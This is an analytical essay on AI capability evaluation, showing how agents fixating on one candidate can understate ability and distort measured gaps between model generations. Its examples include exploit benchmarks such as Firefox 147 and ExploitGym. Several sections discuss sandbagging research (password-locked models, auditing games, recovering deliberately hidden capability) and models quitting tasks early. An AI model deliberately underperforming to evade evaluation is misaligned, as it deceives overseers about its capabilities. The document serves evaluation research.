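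Across all 324 runs, the number of distinct groups per valid experiment had almost no relationship with the final result. Runs that moved further from the original code did slightly better, and so did runs that concentrated on a few directions. But these correlations were only 0.12 and 0.14 in size, so neither is much help in designing an agent.

The ranking depends heavily on a few tasks. Autoresearch beat AI Scientist v1 by an average of 0.060, and two of the 18 tasks account for more than four fifths of that lead. In one of them, a privacy task, Autoresearch improved the result by 0.575 and AI Scientist v1 by 0.008. But on a task about learning image representations, Autoresearch's greedy search improved the result by only 0.003, compared with 0.113 for AI Scientist v2.

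Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes bring improvements and gets stuck when few do. To test this, they built an agent that starts with greedy search and switches to several branches when its progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, the best result. Among the seven agents, Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where changes had often helped and sixth on tasks where they rarely had. The new agent ranked in the top two on both kinds of task.

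This design is sensible because the agent broadens its search only when the current approach stops working. However, the evidence for it is still limited. The researchers designed the agent after seeing the other results and tested it on the same 18 tasks. Its lead of 0.015 over AI Scientist v2 could come from scoring 0.27 higher on a single task, and AI Scientist v2's own results on one task varied by more than that between runs. The new branches also start from the best attempts of the greedy phase. If the agent had fixated by then, those attempts might all be versions of the same approach.

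### Asking for several candidates first

A less compute-intensive way to broaden a search is to ask the agent for several different candidates before it starts. This takes a few hundred tokens and needs no score, but there is little direct evidence that it works. In the closest test, in *FML-bench*, AI Scientist v1 listed its ideas at the beginning and developed each one separately. It used the most tokens and shared last place. It may have done poorly because developing the ideas separately kept it from applying lessons from one to the next.

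A wider search also requires ideas that differ from each other. Over roughly 77 valid experiments per run, AI Scientist v1 tried only about five groups of solutions, though this was more than most of the other agents tried. The solutions were grouped by code structure, which is a rough measure because two different ideas can lead to similar code.

Duplicates make a list of ideas less useful. Suppose eight of the ten ideas the agent lists for the nightly job are different ways to rewrite the query. Trying all ten then gives a 51% chance of success (1 − 0.7²), compared with 96% if the list covers all ten parts of the job. An evaluator can reduce duplication by asking for ideas that differ in a specific way, such as one for each part of the job, and checking the list before the agent begins.

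Some scaffolds bring in candidates from outside the model. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the MLE-STAR agent searches the web for starting points so that it relies less on familiar, outdated models. The list of untried variants in the protein experiment helped in a similar way.

Listing candidates also has no effect if the agent then works only on the first one. The scaffold has to give each candidate a share of the budget, at least until the agent has some evidence about it. In the Firefox test, this might not need extra trials, because requiring each agent to stay with its assigned crash category would make the same 250 trials a broad search. The drawback is that models like Mythos Preview would have to spend most of their trials away from the two bugs they could exploit best.

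## Can fixation make a weaker model look less capable than it is?

It can, if the agent fixates and a user could easily stop it. The argument has four steps:

1. An evaluator sees a low score and concludes that the model lacks the ability.
2. The score is low partly because the agent kept choosing a candidate it couldn't develop.
3. A user could prevent this with one sentence of instructions, or with a simple loop that gives each run a different candidate.
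4. The user would therefore get better results than the evaluator reported.

Fixation affects weaker models more because the salient option is often one that only a stronger model can develop. A strong model loses little or nothing by choosing the same option.

Either step 2 or step 3 can be false, depending on the model and the task. The removal test gives step 2 some support for Sonnet 4.6 on Firefox 147, though the later default run weakened that support. The evidence for step 3 is mixed. A single note of encouragement tripled GPT-5.5's result in the poem experiment, but prompting Sonnet 5 to keep trying barely helped on ExploitBench.

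### METR's three kinds of failure

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, addressed this problem in its 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. Under the guidelines, a score should reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. One reason is that users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might find.

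The evaluator doesn't have to make all these improvements. After some basic elicitation, they judge how easily someone else could fix the remaining failures. They can experiment on practice tasks, but the score comes from separate test tasks.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | Corrects it, even during the final test |
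| Real | No obvious fix | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, then accepts what remains |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | Either corrects it during the test or treats it like a real failure |

METR's examples include versions of fixation in all three categories. METR classifies "fixations" and frequently choosing the same unhelpful action as spurious failures. It classifies pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long and giving up too easily as tradeoffs, and poor reasoning about probabilities as a real failure.

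The agent's fixation in the nightly job example meets two of METR's tests for a spurious failure. An attentive person without special expertise could spot the problem in the log, and the agent keeps failing in the same direction.

But a spurious failure should also have a fix that works almost everywhere. Telling the agent to spread its attempts evenly rescues the fixated agent but nearly halves the success rate of the sensibly focused one, which makes fixation look like a tradeoff. Firefox 147 fits that category even better. METR counts a failure as a tradeoff when an agent's approach doesn't suit its own abilities, and it would take expertise in browser exploits to see from a transcript that two excellent bugs were unsuited to Sonnet 4.6.

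Fixation could also be a real failure of capability. An agent that can't estimate its own chances of success may make a different bad choice on every new task, and no single instruction would correct them all.

Classifying fixation as a tradeoff seems the best default. An evaluator could reclassify it as spurious if a general rule, such as switching approaches after three attempts without progress, helped on some practice tasks and did no harm on the others.

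The classification matters because METR lets evaluators count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That may be reasonable when a software bug stopped an agent that was about to finish, but it would be a mistake when the agent failed because of fixation. In the nightly job, counting those runs as successes would raise the score from 1.5% to 96.5%, although the agent can succeed at most 30% of the time. The evaluator should instead rerun the task without the query. METR warns that its method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss failures that are easy to fix.

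METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It released the guidelines in an early draft, version 0.1, and does not seem to have published a direct successor.

METR's later evaluations rely partly on help from developers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, many of its checks against underestimating the model depended on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. Such help is useful for techniques the developer knows about, but a developer that has never run a removal test can't tell METR that removing a candidate raises the score.

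METR's more recent *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers broader questions, such as whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

### Two purposes of elicitation

A successful run proves that a model can do at least that well, but safety decisions usually require an upper limit on how well it could do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces such a limit for a particular deployment.

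**Human-bounding elicitation** estimates what people could achieve with the model. A red team tries to get dangerous performance out of it, and the result is a valid upper limit only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. When a model fixates, trying the right approach may matter more than expertise. A team of specialists that ran the standard prompt 250 times would measure 1.5% on the nightly job, while an amateur who wrote a loop over the ten parts would reach 30% with nine of them, so a red team should try the loop too.

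**Generalization-bounding elicitation** estimates what the model might do if something in real use brings out behavior that the test did not. Circumstances can remove the fixation without anyone intending to correct it. Suppose a colleague has fixed the noisy query before the agent starts, but the job is still too slow. The agent turns to the other parts and succeeds 30% of the time. Similarly, if Mozilla had patched the two best bugs first, an attacker's agent would have faced something like Anthropic's second version of the test. In such cases, the removal test simulates a situation that the agent might encounter in real use.

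Redwood Research focuses on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, but part of its argument also applies to fixation. General training can remove a bad habit if the habit shows up during that training and lowers the model's reward. Fixation probably shows up, since agents fixate during ordinary tasks such as debugging. But if the salient candidate usually works in training, fixating on it lowers reward only slightly, so training may not remove the habit.

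A sandbagging check that looks for signs of deliberate underperformance could miss fixation, because a fixated agent isn't underperforming on purpose. Anthropic ran sandbagging checks on dangerous-capability evaluations before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview.

Training a model on human demonstrations may not help either. Redwood Research points out that the best strategy for a model may not be the best one for a person. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts. An expert demonstrating the Firefox task might well choose the two best bugs, which would teach a weaker model to make the choice it can't carry out.

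### Is choosing well part of the ability?

A serious objection to correcting for fixation is that it can remove part of what the task is meant to test. Anthropic made triage part of the Firefox task, and a real attacker also has to decide which crashes are worth pursuing. If an evaluator removes the tempting bugs, or assigns a bug to each run, the agent has less triage to do, so a higher score would show only that it does better on an easier task.

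*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes a similar point about scaffolds. Changing how a scaffold organizes planning and action can improve the whole system, but that gain alone doesn't show that the underlying model is more capable.

The objection is particularly strong for the removal test. Anthropic knew which two bugs to remove because it had seen hundreds of successful runs, most of them by a much stronger model. Someone with access only to Sonnet 4.6 would not have had that information.

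Evaluators need to know how much they can help a model before the help replaces the ability they are testing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if it would do so when given some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not.

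The same standard can sort the ways of helping with the nightly job:

- **"Look at every part before you choose one."** This gives away nothing about the job.
- **A loop that assigns each part in turn.** This needs only a list of the parts and a way to check when the job finished.
- **"Leave the query alone."** This is a hint, but a user could learn it by watching a few runs fail.
- **"The file transfer is slow because it copies everything twice."** This supplies much of the answer.

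Only the last one clearly fails the test. On Firefox 147, looping over the 50 crash categories would be reasonable in the same sense, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know which bugs are best. Removing the two best bugs is closer to a hint.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a related distinction for training methods. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behavior more reliable that the model can already reach, and as creation if it extends what the model can reach. By this definition, an instruction that changes only which candidate the agent chooses is elicitation.

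Whether to correct the score for fixation therefore depends on the claim it supports. Forecasts of unattended use, such as the nightly job, and tests of how well the agent makes decisions should use the uncorrected score. But a developer who claims that a model cannot do something dangerous should correct for fixation, because the people who might misuse the model can write a loop.

### A threshold of 10%

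Suppose a developer will add stricter safeguards if a model succeeds at a dangerous task in at least 10% of runs. No laboratory used this threshold.

The model succeeds in 12 of 240 runs, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.9% to 8.5%, so the model seems safely below the threshold. After release, a user adds a sentence that steers the agent away from the candidate it usually chooses, and the success rate rises to 12%.

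More runs would not have prevented this mistake, because it came from the instructions, and the interval covers only random variation between runs with those instructions. More runs would have narrowed the interval around 5% and made the developer more confident.

A safety margin helps only if it is large enough. Here, the user multiplied the success rate by 2.4, so a developer who acted at half the threshold would only just have caught the problem. In the original nightly job, the right instruction multiplies the rate by 20. A developer can't know how large a margin to use without measuring the effect of fixation, for example by assigning candidates.

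The threshold also has to specify how many attempts count. Even without the extra sentence, a user who made three independent attempts would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95³). With ten attempts, the chance would be 40% without the sentence and 72% with it. If the user can tell when an attempt has worked, a limit on the success rate per run is a poor guide to the actual risk.

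The developer could also overestimate the model. If the rise to 12% depended on a hint that no real user could have known, the developer would be restricting the model because of a score that nobody else could reproduce.

### How well do elicitation methods recover hidden abilities?

Researchers test elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and checking how much of it each method recovers. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

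Fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular task, worked well without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Doing the same on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples.

Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly on math when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a good solution to reinforce.

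Fixation could also leave training with no successes to reinforce. In 1,000 runs of the nightly job, the fixated agent would succeed about 15 times, each time by working on a part other than the query, and training could reinforce those runs. An agent that only ever worked on the query would never succeed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test in which a red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models. The blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and classified only one of the five correctly. Changing the prompt improved one of the sandbagging models less than it improved some of the honest ones.

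In one false alarm, the blue team found an honest model suspicious partly because it repeated commands and strategies that had already failed. The model was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team expected a more capable one and mistook ordinary repetition for deliberate underperformance.

Training on one correct demonstration fully restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, although the team tested one of them only after the game. But training could also raise scores above the level the models had been hiding. On a set of hacking exercises, the password raised one model's success rate by 13 percentage points, while training raised it by about 35. The researchers kept whichever stage of training improved the evaluation score most, which would tend to inflate the gain.

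Honest models sometimes improved too. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves from the demonstration, much as they could look up words if the dictionary were in the prompt.

More recent results suggest that no single method is enough. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to give wrong answers and then tried to recover the right ones. The table shows accuracy on a four-choice general-knowledge test. "Opening words" means the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, committing it to answer correctly. "Random noise" means small random changes to all the model's weights. The fine-tuning used four demonstrations and changed only a small set of added weights.

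| Model | No elicitation | Opening words | Five worked examples | Random noise | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 41% | 74% |

Five worked examples were the best of these methods for Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B worse. An evaluator who tried only that method would have drawn opposite conclusions about the two models.

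The ranking of the methods also depends on how the ability is hidden. Niyigaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on password-locked models from an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On one locked version of Mistral, the opening words and the worked examples both reached about 57%, while this kind of fine-tuning averaged 39%. After more training to make the lock harder to break, the opening words reached 61% but the worked examples reached only 27%.

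In these experiments, the researchers trained or told the models to underperform. A fixated agent has no such training or instruction to overcome, so a simple prompt might work better on it. On the other hand, most of these tests used short questions, which don't require a model to abandon hours of work on a failing approach. A closer test would train an agent to prefer a candidate it can't develop, while leaving its skill with the other candidates intact. Researchers would then know the attainable success rate and could measure how much of it each instruction or scaffold recovers.

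### What an evaluator should report

A low score should come with a description of how the evaluator tried to raise it. METR recommends reading every test run that fell short of the best possible result and explaining why the agent failed. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to find one.

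For fixation, the report should also list each candidate the agent tried, how much of the budget it used on that candidate, and the best result it got. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the milder version of the nightly job, where the agent picks the query in 58% of runs. The figures cover 250 runs in which the agent chose freely and 300 in which the evaluator assigned one part of the job, with 30 runs for each part.

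| Candidate | Free runs | Share of budget | Successes | Best result | Successes when assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy query | 145 | 58% | 0 | A fifth of the time saving needed | 0 of 30 |
| Other nine parts combined | 105 | 42% | 13 | Job finished on time | 32 of 270 |

In a full report, each of the nine parts would have its own row, and the evaluator would have retested any part that stood out.

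With these figures, the evaluator could write that the agent succeeded in 5% of runs when it chose freely and in 12% when assigned a part other than the query, and that better instructions might raise both rates. An evaluator who can't do the assigned runs can still fill in every column but the last from the logs of the free runs. Those logs would show that the agent spent more than half its budget on a candidate that never worked, which is reason enough not to treat 5% as the model's limit.

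## Does fixation distort the measured gap between model generations?

Fixation exaggerates a newer model's measured lead when only the older model fixates, and understates it when only the newer one does. Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits is too large, and appears in too many different tests, for fixation to explain much of it. Smaller gaps are less certain because a different budget, scaffold or set of candidates can change or even reverse them.

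### Two generations on the nightly job

Suppose the engineer also tries a newer model that can speed up any of the ten parts, including the noisy query, 90% of the time. It also tends to choose the query, but it scores 90% because it can speed up the query as reliably as any other part. The older agent, which fixates on the query, scores 1.5%, so the newer model's measured score is 60 times as high.

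When each model works on its best candidate, the newer one succeeds 90% of the time and the older one 30%, a ratio of only 3 to 1. Fixation makes that ratio 20 times as large. It has a smaller effect on the difference, which grows from 60 to 88.5 percentage points. Ratios are very sensitive to small changes in a score near zero.

Let A be a model's attainable rate (max dᵢ), and let e be the share of that rate it achieves when it chooses for itself (Σ sᵢdᵢ / max dᵢ). Then

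measured ratio = (A_new / A_old) × (e_new / e_old)

In the example, this is 3 × (1 / 0.05) = 60. The ratio is accurate if both models lose the same share of their attainable rate to fixation.

The table adds two cases where the newer model can't speed up the query either, but it still succeeds 90% of the time with any other part. The ratio between the models' attainable rates is 3 to 1 in every row.

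| Which model fixates on the query | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Measured ratio, newer to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the older | 1.5% | 90% | 60 to 1 |
| Both, in 95% of runs | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3 to 1 |
| Only the newer, in 95% of runs | 27% | 4.5% | 1 to 6 |

When both models fixate equally, the ratio of their scores stays accurate, but the measured gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 3. Both scores also fall below a 10% safety threshold, although the newer model could reach 90% without fixating.

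In the last row, the older model picks among the ten parts at random and beats a much more capable model. This could happen if stronger models are better at spotting the candidate that looks best and so are more drawn to it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also beat GPT-5 in one of the search tasks with planted traps.

The measured gap also depends on the number of attempts. With ten independent attempts in the first case, the older model succeeds at least once 14% of the time and the newer one almost always, so the ratio of their success rates drops from 60 to about 7.

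### Three different effects on Firefox 147

Removing the two best bugs from the Firefox test shrank one of Mythos Preview's leads and widened another. The table shows its lead in the rate of partial success or better, calculated from the rates on *Firefox 147* and Anthropic's later count for Sonnet 4.6. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, assuming independent trials.

| Mythos Preview's lead over | All bugs | Two best bugs removed |
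|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, April run | 19 to 1 (11 to 34) | 7.1 to 1 (5.1 to 10) |
| Sonnet 4.6, later default run | 9.5 to 1 (6.4 to 14) | no second removal run |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.5 to 1 (4.1 to 7.4) | 11 to 1 (7.3 to 17) |

Mythos Preview's rate hardly changed without the pair, so the ratios moved almost entirely because Sonnet 4.6 did better and Opus 4.6 did worse.

Mythos Preview had relied on the pair for full exploits, so its lead over Opus 4.6 fell from 71.6 percentage points (181 against 2) to 4.4 (11 against 0). Someone who saw only the second version would still have ranked Mythos Preview first, but would have had little idea how large the gap between the models was.

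Removing the same bugs can therefore reduce an exaggerated gap, widen another and hide most of a third, depending on which models could use them. The second version is no closer to the models' true abilities than the first, because the removed bugs were a distraction for one model and a real opportunity for another.

The later run of Sonnet 4.6 weakens the evidence that fixation exaggerated the gap. With that run as the baseline, Mythos Preview's starting lead is 9.5 to 1, or 9.9 to 1 if its later run is used too. A drop from either figure to 7.1 to 1 could easily be chance. Combining both default runs of each model gives a starting lead of about 13 to 1.

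Opus 4.6 also represents the previous generation better than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 does, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 grew when the salient pair was removed.

Comparing the better of each model's two April results roughly allows for fixation, though it slightly overstates every model's performance because the results are noisy. The best counts of at least partial success are 213 for Mythos Preview, 38 for Opus 4.6 and 30 for Sonnet 4.6, so Mythos Preview leads by 5.6 to 1 and 7.1 to 1. For full exploits, the best counts are 181, 2 and 2, and fixation on these two bugs can't explain that lead of about 90 to 1 over both weaker models.

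Smaller gaps are less certain. With all the bugs present, Sonnet 5 reached partial control in 33 trials. That is three times as many as Sonnet 4.6 in its April run, but only 1.5 times as many as in its later run, a difference that could be chance. Sonnet 4.6 also succeeded in 30 trials without the pair, almost as many as Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 may be slightly better at developing exploits, slightly better at choosing bugs, or neither.

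The size of the measured gap can depend as much on how success is measured as on which bugs the models choose. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 10 to 1 on full exploits, but by only 1.3 to 1 when partial successes also count. Part of the 10 to 1 lead may come from which bugs Opus 4.8 chose.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tests whether agents can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent one flaw and an input that triggers it. In the main comparison, the agent had two hours per task, and the researchers turned off standard defenses.

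The agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a secret. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used the assigned flaw.

| Successful attacks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the assigned flaw | 157 | 15 | 10.5 to 1 |
| By any route | 226 | 36 | 6.3 to 1 |
| By another route only | 69 | 21 | 3.3 to 1 |

The lead is smaller when successes by other routes count, because 21 of Opus 4.6's 36 successes used something other than the assigned flaw. Opus 4.6 could therefore leave its assigned flaw at least some of the time. Wang and colleagues found that agents usually switched after coming across a more powerful flaw nearby. Less often, agents concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for a new one.

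This is only indirect evidence about fixation. The tester chose the flaw, so an agent that stayed with it may have been following instructions. Both counts come from the same runs, so they don't show what Opus 4.6 would have done if the researchers had removed the assigned flaw or told it to use any route. Nobody measured how long each model worked on flaws it couldn't exploit.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, reports the benchmark developers' estimate that only 60–70% of the assigned flaws allow this kind of attack. On the others, an agent could succeed only by switching to a different flaw, and the main score gives no credit for that.

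The two models may not have had the same instructions either. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. They don't describe the file's contents, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

A longer time limit widened Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 achieved almost all of its roughly 15 successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past two hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 lacks the sustained reasoning needed for harder targets. But an agent that settled on an unworkable method of attack in the first half hour would also have few later successes. Checking the logs could show whether Opus 4.6 kept trying new methods and failed, repeated old ones, or gave up.

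### When the newer model stops sooner

Early stopping can make a newer model score lower than an older one. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 exploited 7 assigned flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. That difference could be chance, but Opus 4.7 had 9 successes by any route and Opus 4.6 had 36, a gap much harder to explain by chance. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often quit after judging the flaw unexploitable.

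On Firefox 147, Opus 4.7 achieved at least partial success 2.3 times as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 evidently had relevant skills that it used less on ExploitGym. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ExploitGym researchers worked with Anthropic to get Opus 4.6's results but not Opus 4.7's.

Opus 4.8 showed a similar weakness when asked to speed up the training of a small language model. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports an average speedup of 50.7 times for Opus 4.7 and 32.6 times for Opus 4.8, over about 30 trials each. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic suggests that it has the ability but uses it less consistently.

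This resembles premature fixation, because the agent treats an early solution as final when that solution could still be improved. A scaffold that prompted the agent to do more rounds might remove much of the difference, but Anthropic does not report trying one.

Ordinary testing errors can distort gaps too. Anthropic repeated the training task because earlier runs had used different kinds of processors. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 1.4 to 1 in the original results and by 2.0 to 1 when every model used the same processors.

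### Do larger budgets widen the gap?

Fixation often distorts the measured gap between model generations, especially on hard tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models at a range of token budgets. Its 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones. In a set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

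AISI measured progress using the 80% time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models from the previous year, the trend in the horizon over time was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A small token budget can hide part of a newer model's lead over an older one. Longer tasks need more tokens, so both models may fail a long task that the newer one could have finished with a larger budget.

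But a larger budget can also widen a gap that comes from fixation. Suppose two models are equally skilled at the nightly job. Neither can speed up the query, each succeeds 30% of the time with any other part, and both start with the query. The older model never leaves it, while the newer one moves to another part after each failure. With one attempt, both score 0%. With three, the older model still scores 0%, but the newer one scores 1 − 0.7² = 51%. This gap reflects a real difference in how the models work, but an evaluator could mistake it for a difference in how well they can develop a candidate.

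*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on AISI's experiments. Most of the researchers work at AISI, so the paper and the post are not independent evidence. The main experiment tested three model generations from each of two developers (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. The paper also includes earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

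All the models in the main experiment used the same scaffold, which summarized long histories and let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the maximum typically used in published tests.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
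| FrontierMath (difficult math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's post reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but it starts from a budget of 1 million tokens. Most of that gain must therefore come at budgets smaller than those in the table.

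The gap widened most clearly on FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off earlier than most of the later models, but this result is based on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the extra tokens raised scores too little to change the gap much.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks on six of the benchmarks to find out what newer models do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, solved the tasks within reach more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, most of the additional tasks within reach were harder ones.

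The study doesn't separate fixation from other causes of failure, but its scaffold probably reduced fixation. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. It also ended an attempt after three equivalent submissions in a row. An agent stuck on one answer could therefore stop improving because the scaffold ended its attempt, with most of its budget unused.

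Telling agents whether each answer was correct also helped on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback gives an agent a reason to abandon a wrong answer, but it also lets the agent keep guessing until it happens to be right.

These budgets are too small to show everything the strongest models can do. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos Preview that the model's results on an external cybersecurity test were still improving at the token limit. The same problem appears with two later models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 on the two-hour version of ExploitGym but falls behind when both have six hours.

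AISI found that even with more tokens, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. Fixation could explain some of these reversals. Others must be due to chance, since a better model will sometimes fail more often when there are only a few attempts per task.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

If stronger models needed less help from the scaffold, poor elicitation would mostly penalize older models and exaggerate their successors' lead. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this idea on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered each question up to three times with each of three scaffolds:

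- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** gives planning, acting and reviewing to three separate roles, all played by the same model.
- **Planner-then-executor** makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

Starace predicted that the strongest models would be least affected by the choice of scaffold. On the easier questions, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did have the largest difference between its best and worst scaffold, at 23 points. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a difference of 28 points, compared with 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's difference was only 6 points. Sensitivity to the scaffold therefore depended more on the model family than on general strength.

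Both Claude models did worst with ReAct on the harder questions. By these figures, Opus 4.7's lead over Sonnet 4.6 would be about 6 points smaller if both models used ReAct than if each used its best scaffold. The elicitation gap can therefore grow with capability, and a poor scaffold can hide part of a stronger model's lead.

The size of these differences is uncertain. The figures for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 exclude runs that hit a software defect, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the differences fall to 14 and 10 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the results don't isolate the effect of its structure. All the models ran without their reasoning modes.

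Agents using the structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often on the harder questions, as we would expect if the scaffolds helped them leave a failing approach. But Starace didn't count how many approaches the agents tried, so the link to fixation is a guess.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger dataset of 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Before their study, only two of those benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold. Most earlier comparisons therefore mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

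Kapoor and colleagues also found that an instruction not to guess in one benchmark led Claude Opus 4.1 and some other models to withhold correct answers because they weren't sure they had enough information. An instruction like this could affect some models more than others, which can change the measured gap between two models even if neither fixates on anything.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data on 18 models to compare the effects of scaffolds and models on scores. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the identity of the model.

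This result is better evidence about value for money than about whether scaffolds matter more than models for raw ability. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made a given accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But stronger models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for cost removes part of their advantage. Most of the scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark.

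The changes in ranking are more relevant to generation gaps. Models ranked in largely the same order across scaffolds on a scientific coding benchmark, but the order changed substantially on most other benchmarks. When the goal is to measure maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing each model with several scaffolds and taking the best result. Every model then needs the same number of tries.

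### Is Mythos Preview's jump real?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in exploit development. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI also found a step up over earlier frontier models.

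Firefox 147 is not one of the benchmarks in the index, so the removal result doesn't affect Epoch AI's estimate. Fixation could still make the jump look too large if the older models lost a larger share of their attainable performance to it than Mythos Preview did, because the trend would then be too low.

But much of the jump comes from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which assign one flaw per task and so leave less room for a bad choice. For fixation to explain the whole gap on ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 would have to be able to exploit about 157 of the assigned flaws but miss 90% of them because it fixated on poor methods. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model in that comparison achieved it on any flaw with the standard scaffold. This points to a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits.

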